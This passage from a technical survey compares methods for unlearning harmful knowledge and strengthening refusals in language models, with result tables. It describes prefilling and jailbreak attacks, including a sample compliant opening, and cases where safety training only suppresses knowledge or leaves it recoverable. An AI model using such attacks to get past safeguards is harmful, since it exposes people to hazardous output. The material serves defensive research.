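On TOFU, SimNPO produced more forgetting than NPO with no loss of utility. The WMDP results matter more for harmful capabilities and are less encouraging. Both preference losses reduced the biology score to chance, but MMLU fell by 15 points with NPO and 11 with SimNPO. RMU lowered MMLU by only 2 points, though it left the biology score slightly higher than the preference losses did. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both preference losses work by driving the model away from its original state, which inevitably reduces utility, and that this loss is most evident when the target is a capability.

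A third benchmark, MUSE, tests whether models can forget news articles and the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, NPO lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten text from 62.9 to 56.9 and SimNPO lowered it to 44.8, but both stayed above the target of 33.3 set by the retrained model. They also lowered the score on articles the model should have retained, from 54.3 to 37.6 and 39.7 respectively. In samples from TOFU, the NPO model repeated itself and inserted German words such as "Hinweis" into English answers.

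*Unlearning That Lasts* disputes the benefit of removing the reference. In its experiments, models trained with SimNPO often drifted away from the base model and lost much of their utility, even with a retain term. The paper attributes this to the forget loss, which doesn't measure distance from the original model. The formulas support this criticism for answers full of stock phrases, which have low perplexity in any fluent model, even one that never saw the forget set. SimNPO keeps pushing such an answer down until the model predicts it badly, while NPO slows once the answer is much less likely than it used to be. A reference is therefore worth keeping when the harmful answers contain a lot of ordinary language. It does the most harm when the forget set mixes things the model has memorised with things it barely knows.

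### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

NPO does not specify what the model should write in place of the harmful answer. DPO adds a preferred answer, but its loss depends only on how much the log-probability gap between the two answers has changed from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal and a harmful answer the same log-probability, −10. After training, the refusal is at −12 and the harmful answer at −20. The gap has grown from 0 to 8, which with β = 0.1 lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the refusal is now about 7.4 times less likely than before. The probability removed from both answers has gone to other answers, which do not appear in the loss.

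Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if probability moves to answers that mean the same as the preferred one, but they found that it can move to answers that mean the opposite. They trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. Researchers had previously attributed the effect to limited model capacity or to training on many examples, but neither explanation fits a model with eight billion weights trained on one prompt.

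In their geometric explanation, the network summarises the prompt in an internal vector, and each token's score is the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector. Training on a preference pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

For example, suppose each token has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for plainness, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share has cancelled out of the difference. The full analysis assumes that training can move the internal vectors freely, which is not true of real networks, so Razin and colleagues checked its predictions on real training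 data.

For longer answers, the theory yields a similarity score for each pair, computed from the model's internal vectors for the two answers. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two models solely to refuse unsafe requests, which both already did most of the time. They generated two answers to each request and used DPO to reinforce the better one. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on new requests.

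Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar worked even better and raised the refusal rate, but keeping much more than 15% brought the problem back. Developers building contrastive data should therefore pair each harmful answer with a clearly different safe one, and track the preferred answer's probability as well as the margin.

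### A refusal, a plausible alternative or no preferred answer

A refusal is the obvious safe answer, and it is easy to supply because the same sentence works for every prompt. In the TOFU experiments of Zhang and colleagues, however, models trained with DPO or on "I don't know" answers also gave such answers to commonsense questions. The near-zero forget quality of refusals in the table is less serious than it looks, because the retrained model answers questions about unfamiliar writers with plausible inventions, and a model that declines to answer is bound to differ from it. Zhang and colleagues accept that refusals may be tolerable if the aim is only to prevent undesirable output, but a refusal gives little evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

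Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, expose this weakness because the steps can contain the information left out of the final answer. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) train such models with a plausible alternative as the preferred response. The model itself first changes the facts in the answer it has to forget, then writes a chain of reasoning that leads to the changed answer. Since the alternatives come from the same model, they match its style.

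Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on these alternatives. In each later round, the current model answers the forget questions again, and its new answers become the rejected ones in a SimPO loss. Li, Chen and Ding chose SimPO to avoid tying the model to a reference model that may still contain the unwanted association. Forgetting was much weaker when they used fixed rejected answers instead of fresh ones, and there was almost none after the initial fine-tuning alone.

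In their most realistic test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 260 questions about public figures' private information, half of which it was meant to forget. Another language model graded DeepSeek's answers and scored how much its reasoning revealed.

| Method | Correct on forget questions | Leakage in the reasoning | Correct on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
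| NPO | 37% | no reasoning left | 23% |
| Refusal in place of the final answer only | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| Refusal in place of the whole response | 26% | 0.25 | 39% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

The third row is the clearest case of suppression, because the model almost never gave the right answer but its reasoning still revealed most of what it had revealed before. CiPO kept nearly everything on the retain side, but its forgetting was only partial. The model still answered almost a third of the forget questions correctly, although the paper's abstract describes the knowledge as completely removed. Results were similar on a second model, based on Qwen3-8B, where forget accuracy fell from 82% to 34%.

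Li and colleagues tested CiPO on a version of TOFU with reasoning steps. After forgetting 10% of the data, the model scored 59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, close to the original model's 62%. NPO and all the refusal methods scored zero. A zero for simple training on refusals suggests that the settings were harsh or the starting model fragile, so the size of CiPO's advantage is uncertain. The published starting model for this benchmark had also scored zero on GSM8K, so Li and colleagues had to train their own.

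They also object to refusals on privacy grounds, because a model that consistently declines to discuss one person reveals that somebody asked for that person's data to be deleted. This objection matters less for weapons knowledge, because the developer has no reason to hide that the model lacks it. But a plausible alternative to a refusal about weapons would be a false protocol, presented as fluently as a true one. *CiPO* tests only the forgetting of facts in question-and-answer form, and Li and colleagues expect the method to need further adaptation for other kinds of data.

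NPO and SimNPO use no preferred answer, so the developer doesn't have to write safe responses or worry about their style. The model's output then depends on the retain term and on whatever was next most likely. In the TOFU samples, the outputs ranged from a plausible invented award to the word "running" repeated over and over.

### Contrast between internal representations

All these losses act on the probabilities of answers. A contrastive loss can also act on the vectors inside the network, pulling those of some texts together and pushing others apart. *WPN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this to pull the model's response to a harmful prompt towards a harmless answer and away from up to five harmful ones. It averaged each text's token vectors, giving more weight to later tokens because in these networks only later tokens carry information about the whole text.

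Chen and colleagues trained OPT and GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion weights on 500 prompts to which the models had given harmful responses. For OPT-1.3B, the share of harmless responses rose from zero to 95.8%, compared with 84.4% for gradient ascent with a KL penalty. The average over nine ability tests was also higher, at 48.7% compared with 44.6%. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the share of harmless responses reached only 64.4%, below the 71.4% for gradient ascent with KL, but the ability average stayed at its original 52.3%, while gradient ascent with KL reduced it to 43.0%. These shares of harmless responses were measured on the training prompts. On prompts that GPT-Neo-2.7B had originally answered safely, 13% of the responses became harmful. Chen and colleagues aimed only to weaken the link between harmful prompts and harmful responses, because they thought complete removal would damage basic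 reasoning too much.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, apply the contrast to the forget and retain sets instead. They argue that losses on the output may leave a forgotten concept inside the network, mixed up with concepts that the model should keep. Their method, CLReg, adds a third term to the usual forget and retain losses. For each forget text, the program takes a paraphrase of it and 32 retain texts, and computes an averaged vector for each in one of the later layers. The added loss has the form of DPO, with similarities in place of log-probabilities:

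CLReg loss = −2τ × average of log σ( ( similarity(forget, paraphrase) − similarity(forget, retain) ) / τ )

The constant τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on retain texts close to the forget text. A small step on this loss moves the forget vector towards its paraphrase and away from the retain text. The forget vector's similarity to the retain text always falls if there is only one such text, but with many it falls only under a condition that held in 94% of the updates Tang and Khanna measured. The proof assumes that only one vector moves, whereas a real update changes the weights and so moves all of them. Tang and Khanna therefore present the proof as motivation and rely on experiments to support the claim.

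Adding CLReg to five unlearning methods, including NPO and SimNPO, improved their overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, though some gains were modest. On the news articles in MUSE, SimNPO's score rose from 0.461 to 0.572, and a measure of the overlap between forget and retain vectors fell from 92.2 to 11.1. Gradient ascent with a retain term gained most, rising from 0.411 to 0.738 on the Harry Potter books. Separating the vectors first, without a forget loss, also made later unlearning by an unmodified method more effective, which is good evidence that the overlap was part of what made unlearning difficult.

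CLReg draws the forget texts into a cluster of their own, which is different from deleting them. The network must still recognise these texts, and the term by itself does nothing to make harmful answers less likely. In principle, a network could keep its hazardous knowledge in that cluster without using it. But Tang and Khanna report that adding CLReg improved forgetting and made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover by further fine-tuning, so the term does more than protect other abilities.

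## Distillation from contrasting teachers: training experiments

NPO and SimNPO make harmful text less likely without specifying what should replace it. In distillation, a teacher model supplies the replacement, either as written answers or as a probability for every token. The teacher is often a copy of the student that behaves more safely because of an instruction in its prompt or a change to its activations. Such a teacher's weights still contain the harmful knowledge, so a student that copies its outputs perfectly may have learned only to act as if the knowledge were gone.

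### Contrasting prompts

Context distillation is the simplest of these methods. The developer adds an instruction to be harmless to each prompt, records the model's answers, and fine-tunes the model to give the same answers without the instruction. This uses one teacher and no contrast, whereas RLCD adds a second teacher, the same model with the opposite instruction.

In the harmlessness experiment, Yang and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, a base model, and just over 40,000 conversations, many of which contained offensive text. They turned each conversation into two prompts that differed only in a short note describing the assistant's next answer as, for example, harmless or harmful. The model answered both prompts, and a program labelled the answer to the prompt with the harmless note as preferred, without examining either answer. They then fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-7B on these labels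 to get a preference model, which scores single answers, and used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to raise the scores of the original model's answers.

The two prompts should be as similar as possible apart from the note, because the preference model learns from every difference between the answers. If the harmful prompt also produced longer answers, for example, training would reward brevity as well as harmlessness.

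The main alternative is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which samples both answers from the same prompt and has a language model judge which is better. Human raters compared the two methods on 200 examples, with each pair of scores adding up to 9. RLCD scored 5.62 for harmlessness and RLAIF 3.38, while their helpfulness was similar, at 4.64 and 4.36. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning procedure, so the advantage came from the preference data. But RLAIF was a weak baseline at this model size. Its preference model agreed with human harmlessness labels only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and RLCD's agreed 52.4% of the time, which is barely better.

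To test the labels separately from the answers, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's answer pairs but replaced its automatic labels with LLaMA-7B's judgments of which answer was better. GPT-4 found the model trained on the automatic labels more harmless in 86.0% of comparisons. When the larger LLaMA-30B wrote and judged the answers, the figure fell to 54.6%. Automatic labels therefore help most when the model is a poor judge of its own answers.

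The comparison with context distillation is less informative about the effect of contrasting teachers, because context distillation used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally on harmlessness (4.51 for RLCD and 4.49 for context distillation), although GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time.

RLCD's labels can be wrong, since a model with a harmful prompt sometimes answers safely. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, therefore use the two prompts a second time to score each pair. Their method is called DLMA. If a₁ is the answer to the safe prompt and a₂ the answer to the harmful one, then

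score = log( p(a₁ | safe prompt) / p(a₁ | harmful prompt) ) − log( p(a₂ | safe prompt) / p(a₂ | harmful prompt) )

Suppose a₁ has a log-probability of −40 under the safe prompt and −52 under the harmful one, while a₂ has −50 and −45. The score is 12 − (−5) = 17, which supports the label. DLMA then trains the model using DPO with an added margin that grows with the score up to a limit, so clearer pairs must end up further apart.

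For pairs that Llama-2-7B had written itself, the sign of the score matched GPT-4's judgement 77.4% of the time, compared with only 55.5% for asking the model which answer was better. On pairs from an existing dataset, the score's agreement fell to 53.8%, so it is of little use for text from other sources.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2 models that they had first trained to follow instructions. The table shows harmfulness scores that a published model assigned to the answers, with lower scores being better. PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless are collections of prompts for testing safety.

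| Method | 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 7B, HH-Harmless | 13B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 13B, HH-Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.28 | 9.75 | 6.05 | 10.04 |
| RLAIF | 6.12 | 9.39 | 5.13 | 8.32 |
| Context distillation | 3.58 | 5.45 | 0.04 | 4.15 |
| RLCD | 3.32 | 5.04 | −0.14 | 3.89 |
| DLMA | 1.92 | 4.69 | −1.11 | 3.25 |

Context distillation has no harmful teacher, yet it achieved between 62% and 87% of DLMA's reduction in these scores, so most of the improvement is possible without a contrast. The best evidence that the contrast helps comes from a version of DLMA that sampled both answers from the same prompt but was otherwise unchanged. GPT-4 preferred the full method in 53% of comparisons and this version in 24%, with ties in the rest. Removing the score from the loss mattered less, with the full method winning 30% of comparisons and losing 17%.

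DLMA also beat the original 7B model when that model was given the safe prompt, by 47% to 18%. The student was therefore safer than its safe teacher, which imitation alone would not explain. In GPT-4's evaluation of answers to helpfulness prompts, DLMA beat the original 7B model by 46% to 15%, and the student's text was about as predictable to GPT-3 as before. These tests measure answer quality and do not show how much factual knowledge the model kept.

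### Contrasting probabilities

Instead of comparing whole answers, a program can compare the probabilities that a safe and a harmful model give to each token. One way to combine them is to multiply the safe model's probability by the ratio of safe to harmful:

target(t) = safe(t) × ( safe(t) / harmful(t) ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the safe model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the harmful model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.5, 1.67 and 2, so the products are 0.15, 0.83 and 0.40. Dividing by their sum, 1.38, gives 0.11, 0.60 and 0.29. The first token, which the harmful model favours, has fallen from 0.30 to 0.11. A student can learn these probabilities directly, or learn from text sampled from them.

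*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route but samples in proportion to the ratio alone. In the example, this gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.12, 0.40 and 0.48, so the third becomes the most likely even though it is the least likely under the safe model. Text sampled this way is often incoherent, so UniDetox discards every token whose probability under the safe model is below a chosen fraction of that model's highest probability. With a fraction of one half, the cut-off in the example is 0.25, which excludes the third token and leaves the first two with probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77.

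The safe model was GPT-2 XL, and the harmful one was a copy fine-tuned on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. To a first approximation, the contrast favours texts whose training gradient points opposite to the weight change caused by the hate speech. Fine-tuning on these texts should move a model away from toxicity. Models with different architectures and vocabularies can also train on them, because they are ordinary text.

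Lu and colleagues used the GPT-2 text to fine-tune three larger base models. They sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt and recorded how often an automatic classifier classified at least one as toxic. The table gives this rate for prompts about people with disabilities, a group that the hate speech data did not cover. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on text sampled from GPT-2 XL without the contrast.

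| Model | Toxicity: original | Plain GPT-2 text | UniDetox text | MMLU: original | Plain GPT-2 text | UniDetox text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 34.4% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 39.3% | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 41.7% | 37.8% | 36.3% |

Training on plain text also reduced toxicity in OPT and Falcon, so part of the effect came from extra training on mostly harmless text. Stronger training, rather than the contrast, may account for some of the rest. Lu and colleagues chose the control's settings separately, and the UniDetox figures in the table come from the higher of two learning rates. At the lower one, a fifth as high, the toxicity rates were 0.56, 0.39 and 0.45, almost the same as with plain text.

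The higher rate also made the models' text less varied. For LLaMA-2, the ratio of distinct words to text length fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Despite this loss, perplexity, which Lu and colleagues measured with the original LLaMA-2-7B, improved from 8.56 to 7.70, perhaps because repetitive text is easier to predict.

The contrast changed the text's political leaning as well as its toxicity. A classifier labelled 51% of the plain GPT-2 text as left-leaning and 23% as right-leaning, compared with 45% and 30% of the UniDetox text. Lu and colleagues interpret this shift as reduced bias. It also illustrates a problem that RLCD's matching prompts are meant to limit, which is that the student learns from every difference between the two sources.

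*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes its training targets from the original model, so it needs no harmful model. At each position in a text that the model should forget, it takes the original model's logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. It subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually came next and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. Suppose the model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.90 and two others 0.08 and 0.02. Subtracting γ = 3 multiplies the first probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05, before renormalisation. The targets are then 0.31, 0.55 and 0.14, so the memorised token is no longer the most likely.

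The target stays fixed, so the loss has a minimum where training can settle, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. The method contrasts the original model's prediction with an edited version of it, which suits text with one correct continuation. But a harmful instruction can take many forms, and lowering the probability of one form's tokens does not necessarily make the others less likely.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo, a family of base models, using passages that these models had memorised. On the version with 125 million weights, UNDIAL with γ = 3 lowered an overlap score for extracted text from 0.202 to 0.111, and a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing fell from 0.718 to 0.674. NPO did about as well at this level of forgetting, scoring 0.114 and 0.685. UNDIAL kept the writing score higher when the model was made to forget more. With γ = 10, it lowered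 the overlap to 0.019 with a writing score of 0.450, while a stronger setting of NPO reached 0.038 with a writing score of 0.026. UNDIAL's average on six question-answering tests hardly changed, from 0.503 to 0.499, but the perplexity of its generated text rose from 17 to 66, so the model's writing did get worse.

On the news articles in MUSE, UNDIAL preserved more utility than competing methods without using a retain set. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added weights, and took the competing methods' results from the original MUSE paper. LoRA may have protected the model's other abilities, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the edited target. The GPT-Neo experiments are better evidence, but they concern memorised passages rather than harmful answers.

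### Teachers with instructions

*DUET* (2026) also uses a teacher with a special prompt, this time to unlearn a topic. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, prompted to refuse questions about the topic and answer others normally. The student gets the same questions without the prompt. At the first position of the answer, training brings the student's logits close to the teacher's for the teacher's K most likely tokens. Because the teacher's logits are the targets, the developer doesn't have to write any answers. Forget and retain questions appear in the same batches under the same loss, so there is no separate retain term.

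A student trained this way can still give a high logit to a harmful token that is not among the teacher's K most likely tokens, because the loss does not cover that token. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) adds the student's own K most likely tokens to the loss, which is the second direction in "bidirectional". If the student gives a harmful token a high logit and the teacher gives it a low one, training now lowers the student's logit.

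They also had a language model rewrite all the training material as questions and answers, including questions on topics close to the forbidden one. It added prefilling attacks, which supply the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here are the detailed instructions". They gave the teacher a different instruction for each goal because one long instruction that combined them all made it refuse too much.

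The main experiment trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. In the table, the first two columns measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. "Nearby topics" is accuracy on harmless questions about topics close to the books. The DUET student learned from a teacher given the combined instruction.

| Model | Forgotten books | General questions | Nearby topics | Prefilling attacks that succeeded | MMLU |
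|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning on desired answers | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Teacher with combined instruction | 6.2 | 60.9 | 26.8% | 13.5% | 60.3% |
| DUET | 3.2 | 71.3 | 26.8% | 39.5% | 49.9% |
| Bidirectional method | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5% | 12.5% | 59.2% |
| Bidirectional method with DUET's loss | 3.2 | 74.0 | 57.6% | 12.5% | 58.2% |

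The last row is the most informative because it changes only the loss. With the new data and instructions, a model trained with DUET's loss performed almost as well as one trained with the bidirectional loss and resisted prefilling equally well. Most of the advantage over DUET therefore came from the data and the separate instructions, although Zhong and colleagues emphasise the loss as well. Adding the second direction mainly helped with general questions, raising the score from 74.0 to 78.1.

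They also tested the method on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and report that it balanced forgetting, general ability and resistance to attack better than its competitors. This test is more relevant to harmful knowledge, but the results appear only in a chart with rescaled axes, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Prefilling is a stronger attack than an ordinary question, and resistance to it suggests that the student learned more than an opening refusal. That resistance does not show whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

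### A teacher that always refuses

A prompted teacher may comply with some harmful requests, and its student will learn from those answers too. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) changes the teacher's activations instead. It compares the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal, then adds that direction to the activations at every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests from seven collections succeeded 4.46% of the time on average against a teacher with a safety prompt and never against the steered teacher.

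This teacher also refuses harmless requests, and a student that copied it completely would do the same. SafeSteer therefore limits the copying to 50 tokens related to safety. To find them, it has the steered teacher generate refusals to harmless instructions, and records the 200 tokens at each position whose probability rises most compared with the original model. The 50 tokens recorded most often form the safety set. Using only the first token of each refusal mostly finds words such as "Sorry". Using the first seven also finds words that explain the refusal, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

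During training, the student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At every position, the loss sums the reverse KL terms p log(p/q) over only the 50 safety tokens, where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. These 50 probabilities need not add up to one, so the sum is not a true KL divergence, and each term is lowest at p = q/e, about 37% of the teacher's probability, rather than at p = q. Minimising the loss therefore moves the student only part of the way towards constant refusal.

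An ablation shows that this limit matters. Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to one, so the loss no longer constrained their total. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell further, from 1.48% to 0.21%, but average capability dropped from 69.2 to 66.1.

The table gives the main results for SafeSteer. Attack success is the average over the seven safety collections, and capability is the average over five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and programming.

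| Model | Attack success before | After | Capability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Capability barely changed, but the safety benefit for the Llama models was small. All four models already refused most of these requests, which left little room for improvement. MoCAN, a competing method, reduced attack success on Llama-3.2-3B to 2.74% but lowered capability to 57.8.

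SafeSteer used less than 1% of the training data of its competitors, so extra data can't explain its results. In other ablations on Llama-3.2-3B, the average of the MATH and HumanEval scores was 44.9 when the loss was restricted to safety tokens and 41.1 when it covered the whole vocabulary. Using forward KL on the 50 tokens gave 41.3. For Qwen3-4B, the differences were below one point.

The method relies on the model's existing ability to refuse, so it does not suit a base model. It is designed to suppress hazardous knowledge by strengthening that ability, without targeting the knowledge itself.

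### Learning from the student's own mistakes

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals teaches a model how to continue a refusal, but doesn't directly teach it what to write after the opening of a harmful answer. Suppose a model begins with a refusal 99% of the time but never returns to refusing once it has started to comply. At most 1% of its answers in an ordinary test will be harmful, but an attacker who can prefill the opening will always succeed.

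Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, prove that if training never evaluates the model after a certain compliant opening, two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from that opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that the probabilities after different openings can vary independently. In a real network they depend on the same weights, so training on one opening may help the model recover from others, but the loss does not guarantee it.

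The method, published in October 2026, trains on answer openings that the student writes. The student receives a harmful request altered by an attack, such as an added suffix, and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the original request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse. At each position, the teacher computes next-token probabilities given what the student has written so far, and the student learns to match them under a reverse KL loss. To save memory, the program keeps separate probabilities only for the teacher's most likely tokens and combines the rest into one group.

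Only answers that an automatic judge labels harmful contribute to this part of the loss. After each round, the trained student becomes the starting point for the next student and teacher, and the program generates new attacks against it. If the teacher would continue a harmful answer after seeing its opening, the student will learn to do the same instead of learning to recover.

A second term, the benign anchor, limits changes to ordinary behaviour. The student answers prompts from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, and the frozen copy scores those answers given the same prompts. The loss penalises divergence between the two models. This is a KL penalty on retain prompts, but it is computed on the student's current answers, so it covers new behaviour that a fixed set of answers might miss.

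Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared self-distillation with Distributional Adversarial Training, which uses a wider variety of harmful prompts but trains on fixed refusals and penalises fixed harmful answers. Self-distillation had a lower attack success rate on two models, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In a prefilling test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they supplied the first few tokens of 59 compliant answers. The self-distilled model refused or changed the subject more often than the adversarially trained one at every prefill length they tried.

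That pattern supports the argument for training on the student's own openings. But the two methods use different training text and different targets, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The self-distilled model also still refused some harmless requests. The teacher has all of the original knowledge, so better recovery means more persistent refusal and isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

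### Distillation that weakens refusals

Distillation on benign tasks can make a student less safe, as Tse and colleagues warned about fine-tuning on harmless datasets. The loss covers only ordinary prompts, so a change that improves an ordinary skill can also weaken the student's refusals without raising the loss.

The SafeSteer experiments include two related failures, although neither involved distillation on benign tasks alone. In the first, Li and colleagues chose the safety tokens from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers instead of the steered teacher's. These were mostly line breaks and other formatting. After distillation on them, attack success on JailbreakBench, one of the seven safety collections, rose from 1% to 75%. The student had learned to insert line breaks instead of refusing, even though the teacher still refused everything.

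The second failure came from DPO on an equal mixture of helpfulness and safety preferences. Average attack success rose from 3.75% to 15.76% on Llama-3-8B and from 4.59% to 8.89% on Qwen2.5-7B, although it fell slightly on the other two models. Safety examples in the training data therefore do not guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests, and developers need to retest refusals even after distillation on ordinary tasks.

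## Experiments on the choice of harmful, safe and ordinary data

In the SafeSteer experiments, a badly chosen set of 50 tokens caused a model to learn to insert line breaks instead of refusing. Badly chosen examples can do similar damage with any loss function.

Training sets combine up to four kinds of data. Harmful text, such as papers on enhancing viruses, contains the knowledge that the forget loss targets. Harmful questions, each paired with a harmful and a safe answer, show the model what to avoid and what to write instead. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, teach the model to tell the two apart. General text protects the model's other abilities, usually through the KL penalty. It cannot replace the harmless questions, because a model can still predict encyclopedia text well while refusing every question that contains the word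 "kill".

### PKU-SafeRLHF

Many experiments take their harmful questions from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset of 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and smaller models based on Llama wrote the answers. For each prompt, a model gave one answer at default settings and ten more at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Ji and colleagues then kept well-formed answers that differed from one another.

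Human annotators, assisted by an AI system, marked each pair as safe or unsafe. They sorted the unsafe ones into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, from harm that a person recovers from without help to harm that needs a national or international response. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same question. In outline, one comparison might look like this:

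| Part | Content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A request for help with a fraud | Serves as the prompt |
| Harmful answer | Workable steps | Gradient ascent and NPO make it less likely; DPO treats it as rejected |
| Safe answer | A refusal with a reason and a lawful alternative | Ordinary fine-tuning makes it more likely; DPO treats it as preferred |
| Labels | Harmful answer: unsafe, economic crime, more helpful. Safe answer: more harmless | Determine which answer DPO prefers |

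The annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the two can conflict, as they do here. They also made a second set of comparisons using a single overall judgement. Reinforcement learning with the separate labels made Alpaca2-7B more harmless than its starting model in 94.0% of comparisons, compared with 88.6% with the overall labels. For the older Alpaca model, the figures were almost equal, at 86.5% and 86.1%. The separate labels were also used with a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

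### How far a list of harmful examples reaches

*Large Language Model Unlearning* used the harmful pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF as a forget set. Gradient ascent reduced the rate of harmful answers to nearly zero on both the training prompts and 200 unseen harmful prompts. The paper concludes that the model forgot the concept of harmful behaviour, not just the examples. However, the classifier used to judge the answers was trained on the same dataset, so it may have missed harms that the dataset omits or mislabels.

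Later tests with jailbreaks make that conclusion doubtful. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, argue that no list can anticipate every harmful request. Their method reverses the usual plan by specifying only what the model should keep, such as medicine, and making it forget everything else. The model writes random text of its own, and the forget loss is the average log-probability of that text. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

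forget loss = Σ p(x) log p(x) = KL(p‖uniform) − T log V

Minimising this loss therefore pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss for one token is −0.94 and the divergence from uniform is 0.45 nats. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the loss reaches its minimum of −1.39 and the divergence is zero. Meanwhile, ordinary training on medical questions and answers preserves the model's abilities in the chosen domain. On other prompts, the model produces gibberish, which a separate program detects and replaces with a fixed refusal.

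Sasaki and colleagues compared this with four methods that each used 40,000 harmful examples or preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, along with the same medical data. Eraser is gradient ascent with random tokens added around each harmful question. SKU fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 jailbreak prompts (100 harmful questions, each disguised in 20 ways) that produced a harmful answer.

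| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Medical training only | 48.6 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| Eraser | 17.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 45.1 |
| SKU | 11.9 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

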